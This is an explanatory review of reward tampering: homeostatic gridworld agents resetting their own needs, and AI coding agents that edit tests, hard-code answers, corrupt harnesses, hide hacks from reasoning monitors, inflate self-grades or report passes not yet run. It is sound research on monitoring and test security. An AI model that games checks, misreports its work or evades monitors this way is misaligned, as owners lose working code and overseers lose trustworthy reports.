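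The agents learned by *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Each run lasted two million steps and had its own random starting point. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training. Some runs did not use *normalisation*, which rescales the results within each batch to a standard spread.

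| Task | Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Over all the DoorKey runs, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and in 71 of 80 without it.

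Metoyer also trained agents that had no needs and got only the task reward. In DoorKey with normalisation on, 11 of 20 runs solved the task. Adding slow-growing needs raised the number to 20, and adding the reset as well cut it to 1. So the needs helped when the agent could satisfy them only by exploring, grasping and opening, but with the reset they were worse than having no needs. In KeyCorridor, the task reward alone was enough in all 20 runs. With normalisation off, agents with only the task reward never solved DoorKey, so the comparison is uninformative there.

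### Satisfied without solving

The agents earned less by skipping the task than they would have by completing it. A failed episode gets no task reward, so it can earn at most 0.75, all of it from the needs. Metoyer calculated that on each of 200 sampled DoorKey layouts, an agent that reset once or twice and took the shortest route would have earned at least 1.46. The trained agents typically earned about 0.7 on the same layouts, which is close to the maximum for a failed episode but less than half of what they could have earned by succeeding.

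A perfect planner would have gained little from the reset. On a smaller grid, where Metoyer could calculate the best plan exactly, the reset added only 0.012 to the total when needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew fast, and the best plan still reached the goal.

The trained agents didn't press the button constantly either. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% and 10% of steps in the two DoorKey settings with slow-growing needs, and on 27% and 19% in the two with fast-growing needs. Their choices overall were close to random. Entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices, can be at most 1.95 with seven actions, and theirs was between 1.84 and 1.94. They picked up the key in most episodes, opened the door in about one in six, and wandered until time had almost run out. Metoyer therefore prefers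 to say that PPO failed to learn the task, not that it learned to tamper.

Random behaviour probably kept all three needs low already, because an agent acting at random would press the reset about 91 times in a full-length episode. Picking up the key then earns almost no reward. At the start of an episode, the need to grasp is 0.5, and picking up the key gives a reward of 0.25. Seven steps after a reset, a need that grows by 1/160 per step has reached only about 0.04, and the reward is about 0.002.

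This explains why the needs stopped guiding the agents, but not why the agents did worse than those with no needs. Metoyer suggests that the frequent rewards from resetting outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal, and that normalisation made this worse by scaling each batch to the frequent rewards. Nobody has tested this. It is also unclear how much the result depends on PPO's settings, which included a small bonus for varied behaviour. That bonus could help keep an agent's choices random once it has little left to gain from its needs.

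The training logs suggest that most of the agents never learned the task. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with a reset, the agent reached the goal at least once, usually early in training. Two of those runs went on to solve the task. The success rate clearly rose and then fell in only seven of the other 77.

The earlier results about delusion boxes and editable goals describe what a perfect planner would do. For such a planner, Metoyer's reward is nearly harmless because the bound removes the incentive to abandon the task, but the bound doesn't ensure that a learner will find the task.

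Some agents without the reset also went wrong by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, since each pickup relieved the need to grasp. With normalisation on, Metoyer found this in none of 20 DoorKey runs when needs grew by 1/160 per step, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. This was also a losing strategy, because the other two needs filled up in the meantime. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20, the agents lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode.

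### The predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of training, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. Five of them concerned repeated pick-ups:

- A formula for how tempting repeated pick-ups would be gave the wrong numbers.
- Agents did not seem to fall into the habit because they had yet to find the goal. Starting them in the goal's room early in training made no difference.
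- Larger rewards for relieving needs did not reliably make it more common.
- It did not persist in KeyCorridor.
- A control that paid for each event only once, and so should have prevented it, appeared to show it in all ten runs. The label was at fault, since it also caught agents that were merely dragging out the episode.

The other four were about learning and the reset. Needs that grew back didn't speed up learning. Normalisation didn't increase heavy pressing, because every run with the reset already met that definition. Few agents partly learned the task and then lost it. A penalty of 0.1 per press did not prevent agents from solving the task.

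No outside service recorded when Metoyer wrote the predictions, so readers have to trust the stated dates. The main result hardly depends on this, because a fall from 71 solved runs to 2 is far too large to be chance. A more serious limit is that all the results come from one learning method and two small puzzles.

### Charging for the reset

In another set of DoorKey runs, with slow-growing needs and normalisation on, Metoyer charged the agent for every press.

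| Price per press | Solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Average success over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 60% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 82% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | – | 90% |

Metoyer had expected about 3 of 20 runs to succeed with a penalty of 0.1 per press. On the small grid, a perfect planner stops pressing when the penalty exceeds 0.0114, so 0.1 should have been far more than enough to stop the pressing, while 0.01 was slightly too low. At 0.01, the typical agent pressed 27 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.27, and still failed. Metoyer did not test any penalties between 0.01 and 0.1.

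The penalty for pressing the button works partly because Metoyer subtracted it from the task reward, where the reset couldn't cancel it. If pressing had instead raised a fourth need, such as fatigue, and the same button had set that need to zero, the penalty would have had no effect.

A bounded reward also limits the penalty needed to deter pressing, which an unbounded reward does not. The drive is 3 when all three needs are at 1, so the total reward from the needs over an episode lies between 0.75 − 3 = −2.25 and 0.75. Pressing can't improve an episode by more than 3, so a perfect planner would never press if the penalty were higher than that.

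To penalize an action, a designer has to know that it exists and detect each use. Metoyer could do both because the reset was a single labelled action. The thermostat that could plan would have looked for an easier trick than the lamp, and a learning agent might stumble on one. Penalties also work poorly when the same action is sometimes legitimate, since a penalty on eating would discourage meals as well as binges. Removing the action altogether works better where a designer can do it. Even with a penalty of 1, agents that could reset their needs learned more slowly than those that couldn't.

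### Body, gauge or target

Which route the reset takes depends on what the needs represent. If a need is a real deficit, such as a shortage of food, setting it to zero fills the agent's stomach. That would be the world route, and it takes remarkably little effort. If the need is only a gauge of the deficit, the reset makes the gauge show "full" while the stomach is empty, which is the sensor route.

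In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal calculates its reward from what it tastes, but its body changes according to what it absorbs. They use this distinction to explain an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Water by either route was equally effective at making the animals stop. Saccharin, by contrast, tastes sweet but has no calories, and Keramati and Gutkin attribute its appeal to the animal overestimating how much hunger it will relieve.

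A false estimate of this sort can push total reward past the bound. Suppose an animal has a deficit of 0.5, which makes its drive 0.5² = 0.25, and each sip of saccharin tastes like 0.1 units of food. The first sip gives a reward of 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09. The actual deficit is still 0.5, so the next sip gives 0.09 again, and after three sips the total reward is 0.27, more than the starting drive. This can't happen with Metoyer's reset, because it overwrites the same numbers that determine the next reward.

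In Metoyer's gridworlds, an agent whose needs reach 1 loses reward but suffers no other harm. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes homeostatic agents as having a vulnerable body, so an agent in poor condition finds it harder to look after itself. Metoyer's agents have no such body, so it is hard to regard the reset as equivalent to eating a meal. Their needs are meant to track whether the agent has explored, taken the key and opened the door, and a reset makes them inaccurate. The reset therefore seems better described as a change to the sensor. Metoyer likewise classes it as tampering with the reward function's input.

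But the needs could also be read in a third way, because Metoyer stores only the gap between the agent's state and its target. If the agent's level of something is 0.5 and the target is 1, the need is 0.5. Raising the level to 1, misreading it as 1 or lowering the target to 0.5 would each bring the need to zero. As with the cold-sensing channel in a mouse's skin, there is no separate target to inspect.

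### Set-points that move

To test the reference route, an experimenter would have to store the set-point separately and let the agent change it. No published experiment seems to have done this with a homeostatic agent. In the closest experiments, a fixed rule moves the set-point.

Khan and Lowe (2024), in *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, simulated an agent that loses energy at every step and dies when it runs out. With its energy set-point fixed at 0.7, the agent survived for 41% of the 300 steps on average. When a signal modelled on the stress hormone cortisol could move the set-point, it survived for 89%, and the set-point rose to 0.81 on average. A higher target gives the agent a reason to eat more and build up a reserve, which is the opposite of removing an error by lowering the target.

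In Khan (2025), *[Social] Allostasis*, the target moves the other way. Rising stress lowers the energy target of simulated animals living in groups of six, and the target drifts back towards 0.7 when the stress levels off. These animals lived about 13% longer on average than animals with fixed targets, though the estimate ranged from 0.3% to 26%. The advantage was greatest when the food supply changed suddenly.

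Both studies report survival and how close the agents stayed to their set-points. Survival is the better measure, because an agent can end up close to its set-point simply because the set-point has moved towards its present state. Khan's rule limits this movement. The set-point can't drop below 0.5, much like a software limit on a plant's set-point, and the constant pull towards 0.7 resists the kind of drift that Meadows described.

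Targets that follow results can also do harm. *The emergence of segregation* (2020) simulates people who learn to coordinate while their aspirations drift towards the average payoff they have received. Slow drift made little difference, but at moderate rates coordination broke down.

*A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* presents a model of addiction in which the simulated person's own behaviour moves the set-point for reward. The set-point deteriorates during drug use and recovers during healthier behaviour. The person doesn't choose the change, which is a side effect of taking the drug.

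*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a task in which an agent can change itself. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a gold coin and can earn an extra 5 by drinking whisky on the way, but drinking it changes how the agent behaves afterwards. On-policy learners such as SARSA cope with this better than off-policy learners such as Q-learning. But the whisky doesn't change the reward function, so this isn't an editable target either.

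Whether an agent gains reward by editing its set-point depends on which set-point the program uses to calculate the drive after the edit. Suppose the drive is the square of the gap between the agent's energy and its set-point. With energy at 0.2 and the set-point at 0.7, the drive is 0.25. If the agent moves the set-point to 0.2 and the program uses the new value, the drive falls to zero and the agent gets a reward of 0.25, as much as for a full meal. If the program keeps using the old value, in line with Everitt and colleagues' advice to judge the future by the current goal, the agent gets no reward for the edit. A PPO agent with the first kind of reward might well fail as Metoyer's agents did. Its energy would keep falling, though, and if it died at zero, as Khan and Lowe's agent does, the experimenter could see the harm without checking the set-point.

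## AI coding agents: fixing the program, the test report or the test

Metoyer put the reset button into the gridworlds on purpose. AI coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run commands and submit work, often have something similar that nobody planned. An agent writes some code, runs the project's tests, reads the report and tries again until the tests pass. The tests are usually in the same folder as the program, so an agent that can edit the program can often edit the tests too.

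In this loop, the controlled quantity is the program's behaviour. The test run and its report are the sensor, the answers the tests expect are the reference, and a failing test is the error.

### One failing test

Suppose a function should give the number of days in February but returns 28 for every year. A test calls it for 2024 and checks that the result is 29. Any of four changes would produce a pass. The last column gives the function's result for 2028, another leap year, which no test covers.

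| Change | Answer for 2024 | Expected answer | Test result | Answer for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 29 | Fail | 28 |
| Add the leap-year rule | 29 | 29 | Pass | 29 |
| Force the test run to report a pass | 28 | 29 | Pass | 28 |
| Change the expected answer to 28 | 28 | 28 | Pass | 28 |
| Return 29 for 2024 only | 29 | 29 | Pass | 28 |

Adding the leap-year rule to the function corresponds to changing the world. Forcing the test to report a pass corresponds to changing the sensor, and editing the expected answer corresponds to changing the target. Neither of these last two changes fixes the function.

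Returning 29 for 2024 only, which programmers call special-casing or hard-coding, is harder to classify. The function has changed and the test reports its answer correctly, but this isn't the change the owner wanted. As with the lamp under the thermostat, the route depends on the owner's goal. It would be the world route if the owner wanted only a green test, but for an owner who wants a working calendar, it makes the test a poor measure of whether the program works.

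*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team, measures how often a model in training took shortcuts when trying to repair real software. The model tampered with the tests' expected results (the "test oracle") in 3.7% of attempts and with the system that runs the tests (the "evaluation harness") in 8.3%. Comparing the expected results with the originals would expose the first kind of tampering but could miss the second. More often, in 30% of attempts, the model wrote code fitted to the visible tests.

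None of these shortcuts seemed to help. Attempts that changed the expected results passed the final check 47% of the time, those that changed the harness 41%, and those fitted to the visible tests 52%, compared with 60% for all attempts. The team had already secured the tasks against several known shortcuts, which may explain the lower pass rates, but the model may also have taken shortcuts mainly on tasks it found hard. Attempts that fetched a published solution did better, passing 72% of the time. An agent that copies the real fix has repaired the program, so for an owner who wants working software, this counts as changing the world. But the team wanted to train a model that can find repairs itself.

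### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is often hard to tell whether an agent passed a test honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest passes impossible. A language model altered the tests for 103 hard single-function puzzles from the LiveCodeBench collection and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. A "one-off" task has one wrong expected answer, as if the February test expected 30. A "conflicting" task has two tests that contradict each other, as if one expected 29 and the other 30. For the repairs, the researchers dropped any altered test that the code could pass with the original fix or with no fix.

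Agents had instructions to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. The correct outcome was therefore for a flawed test to keep failing, and the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

On the one-off repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time and its o3 39%. Among Anthropic's models, the rates were 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Opus 4.1 and 48% for Sonnet 4. The models cheated less on the puzzles, and GPT-5 did so on only 2.9% of the one-off ones. Difficulty doesn't seem to drive the cheating, since models cheated more on the impossible versions of repairs that had been easy.

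Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of cheating. Models edited the tests, special-cased the tested inputs, or made the program record earlier calls so that it could return different outputs for the same input. They also created values that count as equal to whatever a test compares them with, which corrupts the comparison without changing the target. On the conflicting repairs, Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

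Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) object in *EvilGenie* that many of these "cheats" corrected a wrong test, which a developer might welcome. An agent that changes the February test from 30 back to 29 moves the target to where its owner wanted it. But the instructions forbade this, and an agent that edits the target whenever it thinks the target is wrong will sometimes make a mistake. If the agent reports the flaw instead, the owner can decide whether to change the test.

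Those rates are for models from 2025, and newer models vary widely. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave the puzzles to three Claude 5.5 models. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 one-off puzzles (43%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 60. All three cheated by special-casing, and none passed a conflicting puzzle, where one special case isn't enough. Gabor and colleagues read the earlier results as showing that Sonnet 4 cheated on about 5% of the puzzles when it had a full set of tools. The set-ups weren't identical, but the comparison gives no sign of steady improvement across Sonnet versions.

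Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used similar problems and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports cheating rates of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview and 45% for Opus 4.6 on a different set of impossible coding problems.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The Decoder reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

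### Locking and hiding the tests

The simplest way to protect a test is to stop the agent from editing it. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only and reversed any edits before scoring, cheating fell, especially for Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing them. The agents could no longer change the reference, but they could still cheat through special-casing and false comparisons, which need only their own code. Honest performance on the unaltered tasks held up well.

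Hiding the tests completely reduced cheating almost to zero, since an agent can't tailor its code to tests it hasn't seen. But honest performance also fell, because the agent had to get the program right without feedback, like a thermostat without a thermometer.

A compromise is to show the agent some tests and hold back others. In the February example, the agent would see the test for 2024, and the owner would test 2028 afterwards. Gabor and colleagues tried this on 154 puzzles, nearly all of which a program could solve without cheating. They held back 30% of each puzzle's tests, up to ten, and compared coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

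Across the three agents, 14 programs passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers judged that seven of these were cheating and three used rough rules that don't solve the general problem, such as working out small cases and returning a fixed answer for large ones. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Hidden tests therefore give false alarms. They can also miss bad code, since three other rough solutions, from Anthropic's agent Claude Code, passed every visible and hidden test.

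Each agent hard-coded answers or altered the test files on at most about 2% of the 145 clearly stated puzzles, and none of these cheats got a wrong program past the hidden tests. On nine puzzles whose tests rejected some valid answers, the agents hard-coded answers between 22% and 44% of the time. Nine puzzles are too few for a precise rate, but the results suggest that a bad reference can lead an agent to cheat even when the task is possible.

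Larger programs give an agent more ways to pass the visible tests without doing what the owner wants. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set 30 tasks ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every task, but the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

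Zhao and colleagues call this gap a measure of reward hacking, which seems too strong. An agent can build each feature honestly and still fail to make the features work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the problem were lack of skill. Whatever the cause, the gap shows how far a passing test report can overstate the quality of a program.

Held-out tests won't help if the program can interfere with the test run itself. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with a second evaluator that ran outside the usual test framework, called the function directly and compared the answers as text. This blocked three known tricks, which falsify the run's exit status, the comparison or the report. It didn't block hard-coding, because it used the same test cases as the ordinary tests.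 A program could also fail this evaluator for unrelated reasons, so a failure counted as a hack only if the program's code also contained one of the tricks.

An agent may also find out what the hidden tests contain. Højmark and colleagues describe METR's finding that, in its intermediate submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. These submissions let it inspect the sensor, which in this case is the tests. Limiting the feedback from each submission would make this harder but would also give honest agents less to learn from.

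### Instructions, warnings and permission to stop

Instructions can change which route an agent takes, though they don't remove any. Zhong and colleagues compared several prompts on the conflicting puzzles. Under the loosest prompts, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time and o3 more than 85%. Under the strictest, which told agents to stop and explain any flawed test, the rates were 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The wording made no significant difference to honest performance on the original puzzles. It had less effect on cheating in the software repairs, where a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

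In these experiments, letting agents keep submitting after a failure raised the average honest pass rate from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. When agents could end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less. The option interfered fairly little with honest work. It is like letting a runner with an impossible target tell the coach that the target is wrong.

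A single sentence in the instructions can also increase cheating. Vaid found that 4 of 68 agents cheated when they had an empty record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, even though the rule against cheating remained. The sentence may have led agents to treat the test result, rather than a correct program, as the goal.

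Ghosh tried adding single sentences to Sonnet 5.5's instructions. The table shows how many one-off puzzles the model cheated on and how many ordinary puzzles it passed honestly.

| Added sentence | Cheated, of 60 | Passed honestly, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 29 |
| An AI reviewer will check the full transcript for cheating | 8 | 29 |
| A person will review the work | 6 | 28 |
| The session is recorded | 6 | 29 |
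| Do not special-case tests | 1 | 28 |

The experiment used only 30 ordinary puzzles, so it could have missed a small loss of honest work. The reduction in cheating is much clearer, and the reduction with the recording notice appeared again when Ghosh repeated the comparison.

Sonnet might have moved its cheating to somewhere it thought nobody was looking. To test this, Ghosh told it that the session was recorded, and falsely added that it also had a private command line that nobody recorded or reviewed. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 puzzles, compared with 6 when it had only the recording notice, and never used the private command line to write a cheat. The experiment was large enough to rule out a full return to the original cheating rate, but it could easily have missed a smaller shift.

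The plain rule against special-casing worked best even though it mentioned no observer, so the risk of getting caught probably isn't the whole explanation. But an agent could also infer from the rule what a checker might look for, and Ghosh's data can't separate the two effects.

Warnings from other agents reduced cheating in Vaid's teams. When one teammate had cheated, 61 of 80 agents also cheated. A warning about the faulty test from one honest teammate reduced that to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models tested. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when the record showed an accepted cheat.

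### A record the agent can't edit

Ghosh's agents worked in a closed environment with no network connection. A program outside that environment signed a record of every command and file change, and hidden tests ran on a copy of the agent's files after the agent had stopped. A signed sensor reading can still be false if someone heats the sensor, but Ghosh's record covers the agent's own actions, so it would include that kind of tampering.

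In three runs, Sonnet changed a test so that the impossible check passed, ran it, and restored the original in its next step. The changes appear in the record, but someone who inspected only the final folder would have found the target unchanged.

The record also showed that 16 of the 55 cheats were already in the agent's first version of the program, before it had run any tests. The number of failed runs beforehand didn't distinguish cheats from honest attempts. The agents often wrote a special case for a contradiction as soon as they read it, so a safeguard that waits for signs of frustration would often come too late.

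Fixed rules applied to the record caught only 27 of the 55 cheats, because a special case can look like ordinary code. A language model acting as judge caught all 55, but it also flagged 5 of 202 passes on the ordinary puzzles. In three of those, the agent had adapted its code to fit a defective test. Judges do worse on bigger programs. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the software repairs. One monitor accepted an agent's excuse that its wrong code preserved "backward compatibility".

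A false record can also mislead a judge. Ghosh wrote a scripted agent that read a forbidden password, sent it out and then deleted those steps from its own transcript. A simple keyword judge found nothing wrong in the transcript, but the signed record still contained the deleted steps. In 40 runs with the same opportunity, Sonnet never altered its transcript. The statistical upper limit on the true rate is about 9%, so this doesn't rule out such tampering.

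Asking the agent about its changes worked surprisingly well. After each task, Ghosh requested a final report on what the agent had changed and why, and all 55 reports from cheating runs named the special case. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus did not mention the special case in any of their 52 cheating runs. Asking afterward can't prevent cheating, but it gives the owner a chance to reject the work. It might be less reliable with a model that expects to be penalized for an honest answer.

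Rejecting one agent's cheat doesn't necessarily stop others from cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the shared record, where it was nearly always marked as rejected. Agents could see in the record that the method had failed review, but also how to pass the test. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced how many hacks agents delivered, though separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions too.

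### When a model marks its own work

A model whose reward is its own grade is both the agent and the sensor. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, a model wrote an answer, graded it between 0 and 1, and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside check. In a third, it received the outside reward and gave no grades.

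When Llama's reward for writing summaries was its own grade, it soon graded itself at about 0.95, while its outside score was about 0.05. With outside rewards and no self-grading, it scored about 0.20. Once the grade is always high, the reward no longer depends on the summary, so training does little to improve the writing, much as the clamped thermostat did not warm the cold room.

When self-grades no longer determined the reward, models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades did determine it. On arithmetic and film reviews, where right answers are clear, models inflated their grades little or not at all without the reward. Self-grading didn't always lead to poor work. Mistral got 75% of its sums right while still inflating its grades.

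These models were far smaller than current coding agents, and giving oneself a high grade is about the easiest form of tampering. A coding agent that reports its own success is in a similar position if nobody reruns the tests. In 5 of Ghosh's 40 runs with an editable transcript, Sonnet reported that the tests had passed before it had run them. The tests acted as an outside sensor, and after they failed, Sonnet corrected all five reports.

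### Training by a grader

Many coding agents are trained with a grader that runs tests, so training can reinforce any behavior that passes. Hu and colleagues trained four open models with a grader vulnerable to three known tricks. When the instructions described the tricks, the models passed this grader increasingly often, while their pass rate with a stricter evaluator stayed near zero. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

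Reading the models' written reasoning didn't reliably reveal their hacks. In a second version, the models had learned about the test environment from earlier training documents, and their instructions didn't mention cheating. Two of the four models hid or disguised nearly all their hacks in their reasoning, and the other two did so with about 30%.

Training can also make a model more responsive to a grader's preferences in general. Højmark and colleagues applied the method they had used on o3 to models that others had trained to cheat on tests. They reversed each model's belief about which coding style the grader preferred and measured how much its use of that style changed. The average change was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the change rose from 2 points to 15. The styles had nothing to do with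 cheating, so the models had apparently learned something broader than a few ways to cheat.

The safeguards may work on a model that follows the grader only where it expects a check. Such a model could obey a notice about recording and ignore the same rule elsewhere. Sonnet's behaviour with the supposedly private command line is evidence that it doesn't follow the grader, but nobody has run that test on the o3 versions. Asking models directly may not settle the question, because Højmark and colleagues found that some models sided with the user over the grader because they recognised the conflict as a test.

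The Qwen team added a monitor to the training to try to stop cheating from becoming a habit. The monitor examined the commands, file changes and network use in each attempt, and lowered the reward for suspicious steps even when the final program passed. The team regularly reviewed new attempts and added any new shortcuts it found to the monitor's checks. Unlike Metoyer's penalty on the reset, this one could extend to tricks nobody had listed at the start.

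Across three sets of software repairs, the monitor reduced passes that involved a suspected shortcut from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, while passes without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a team that watched only the test report would have concluded that the monitor had made the model worse. The same monitor also classified the passes, so any shortcut it couldn't recognise would have been counted as a clean pass.
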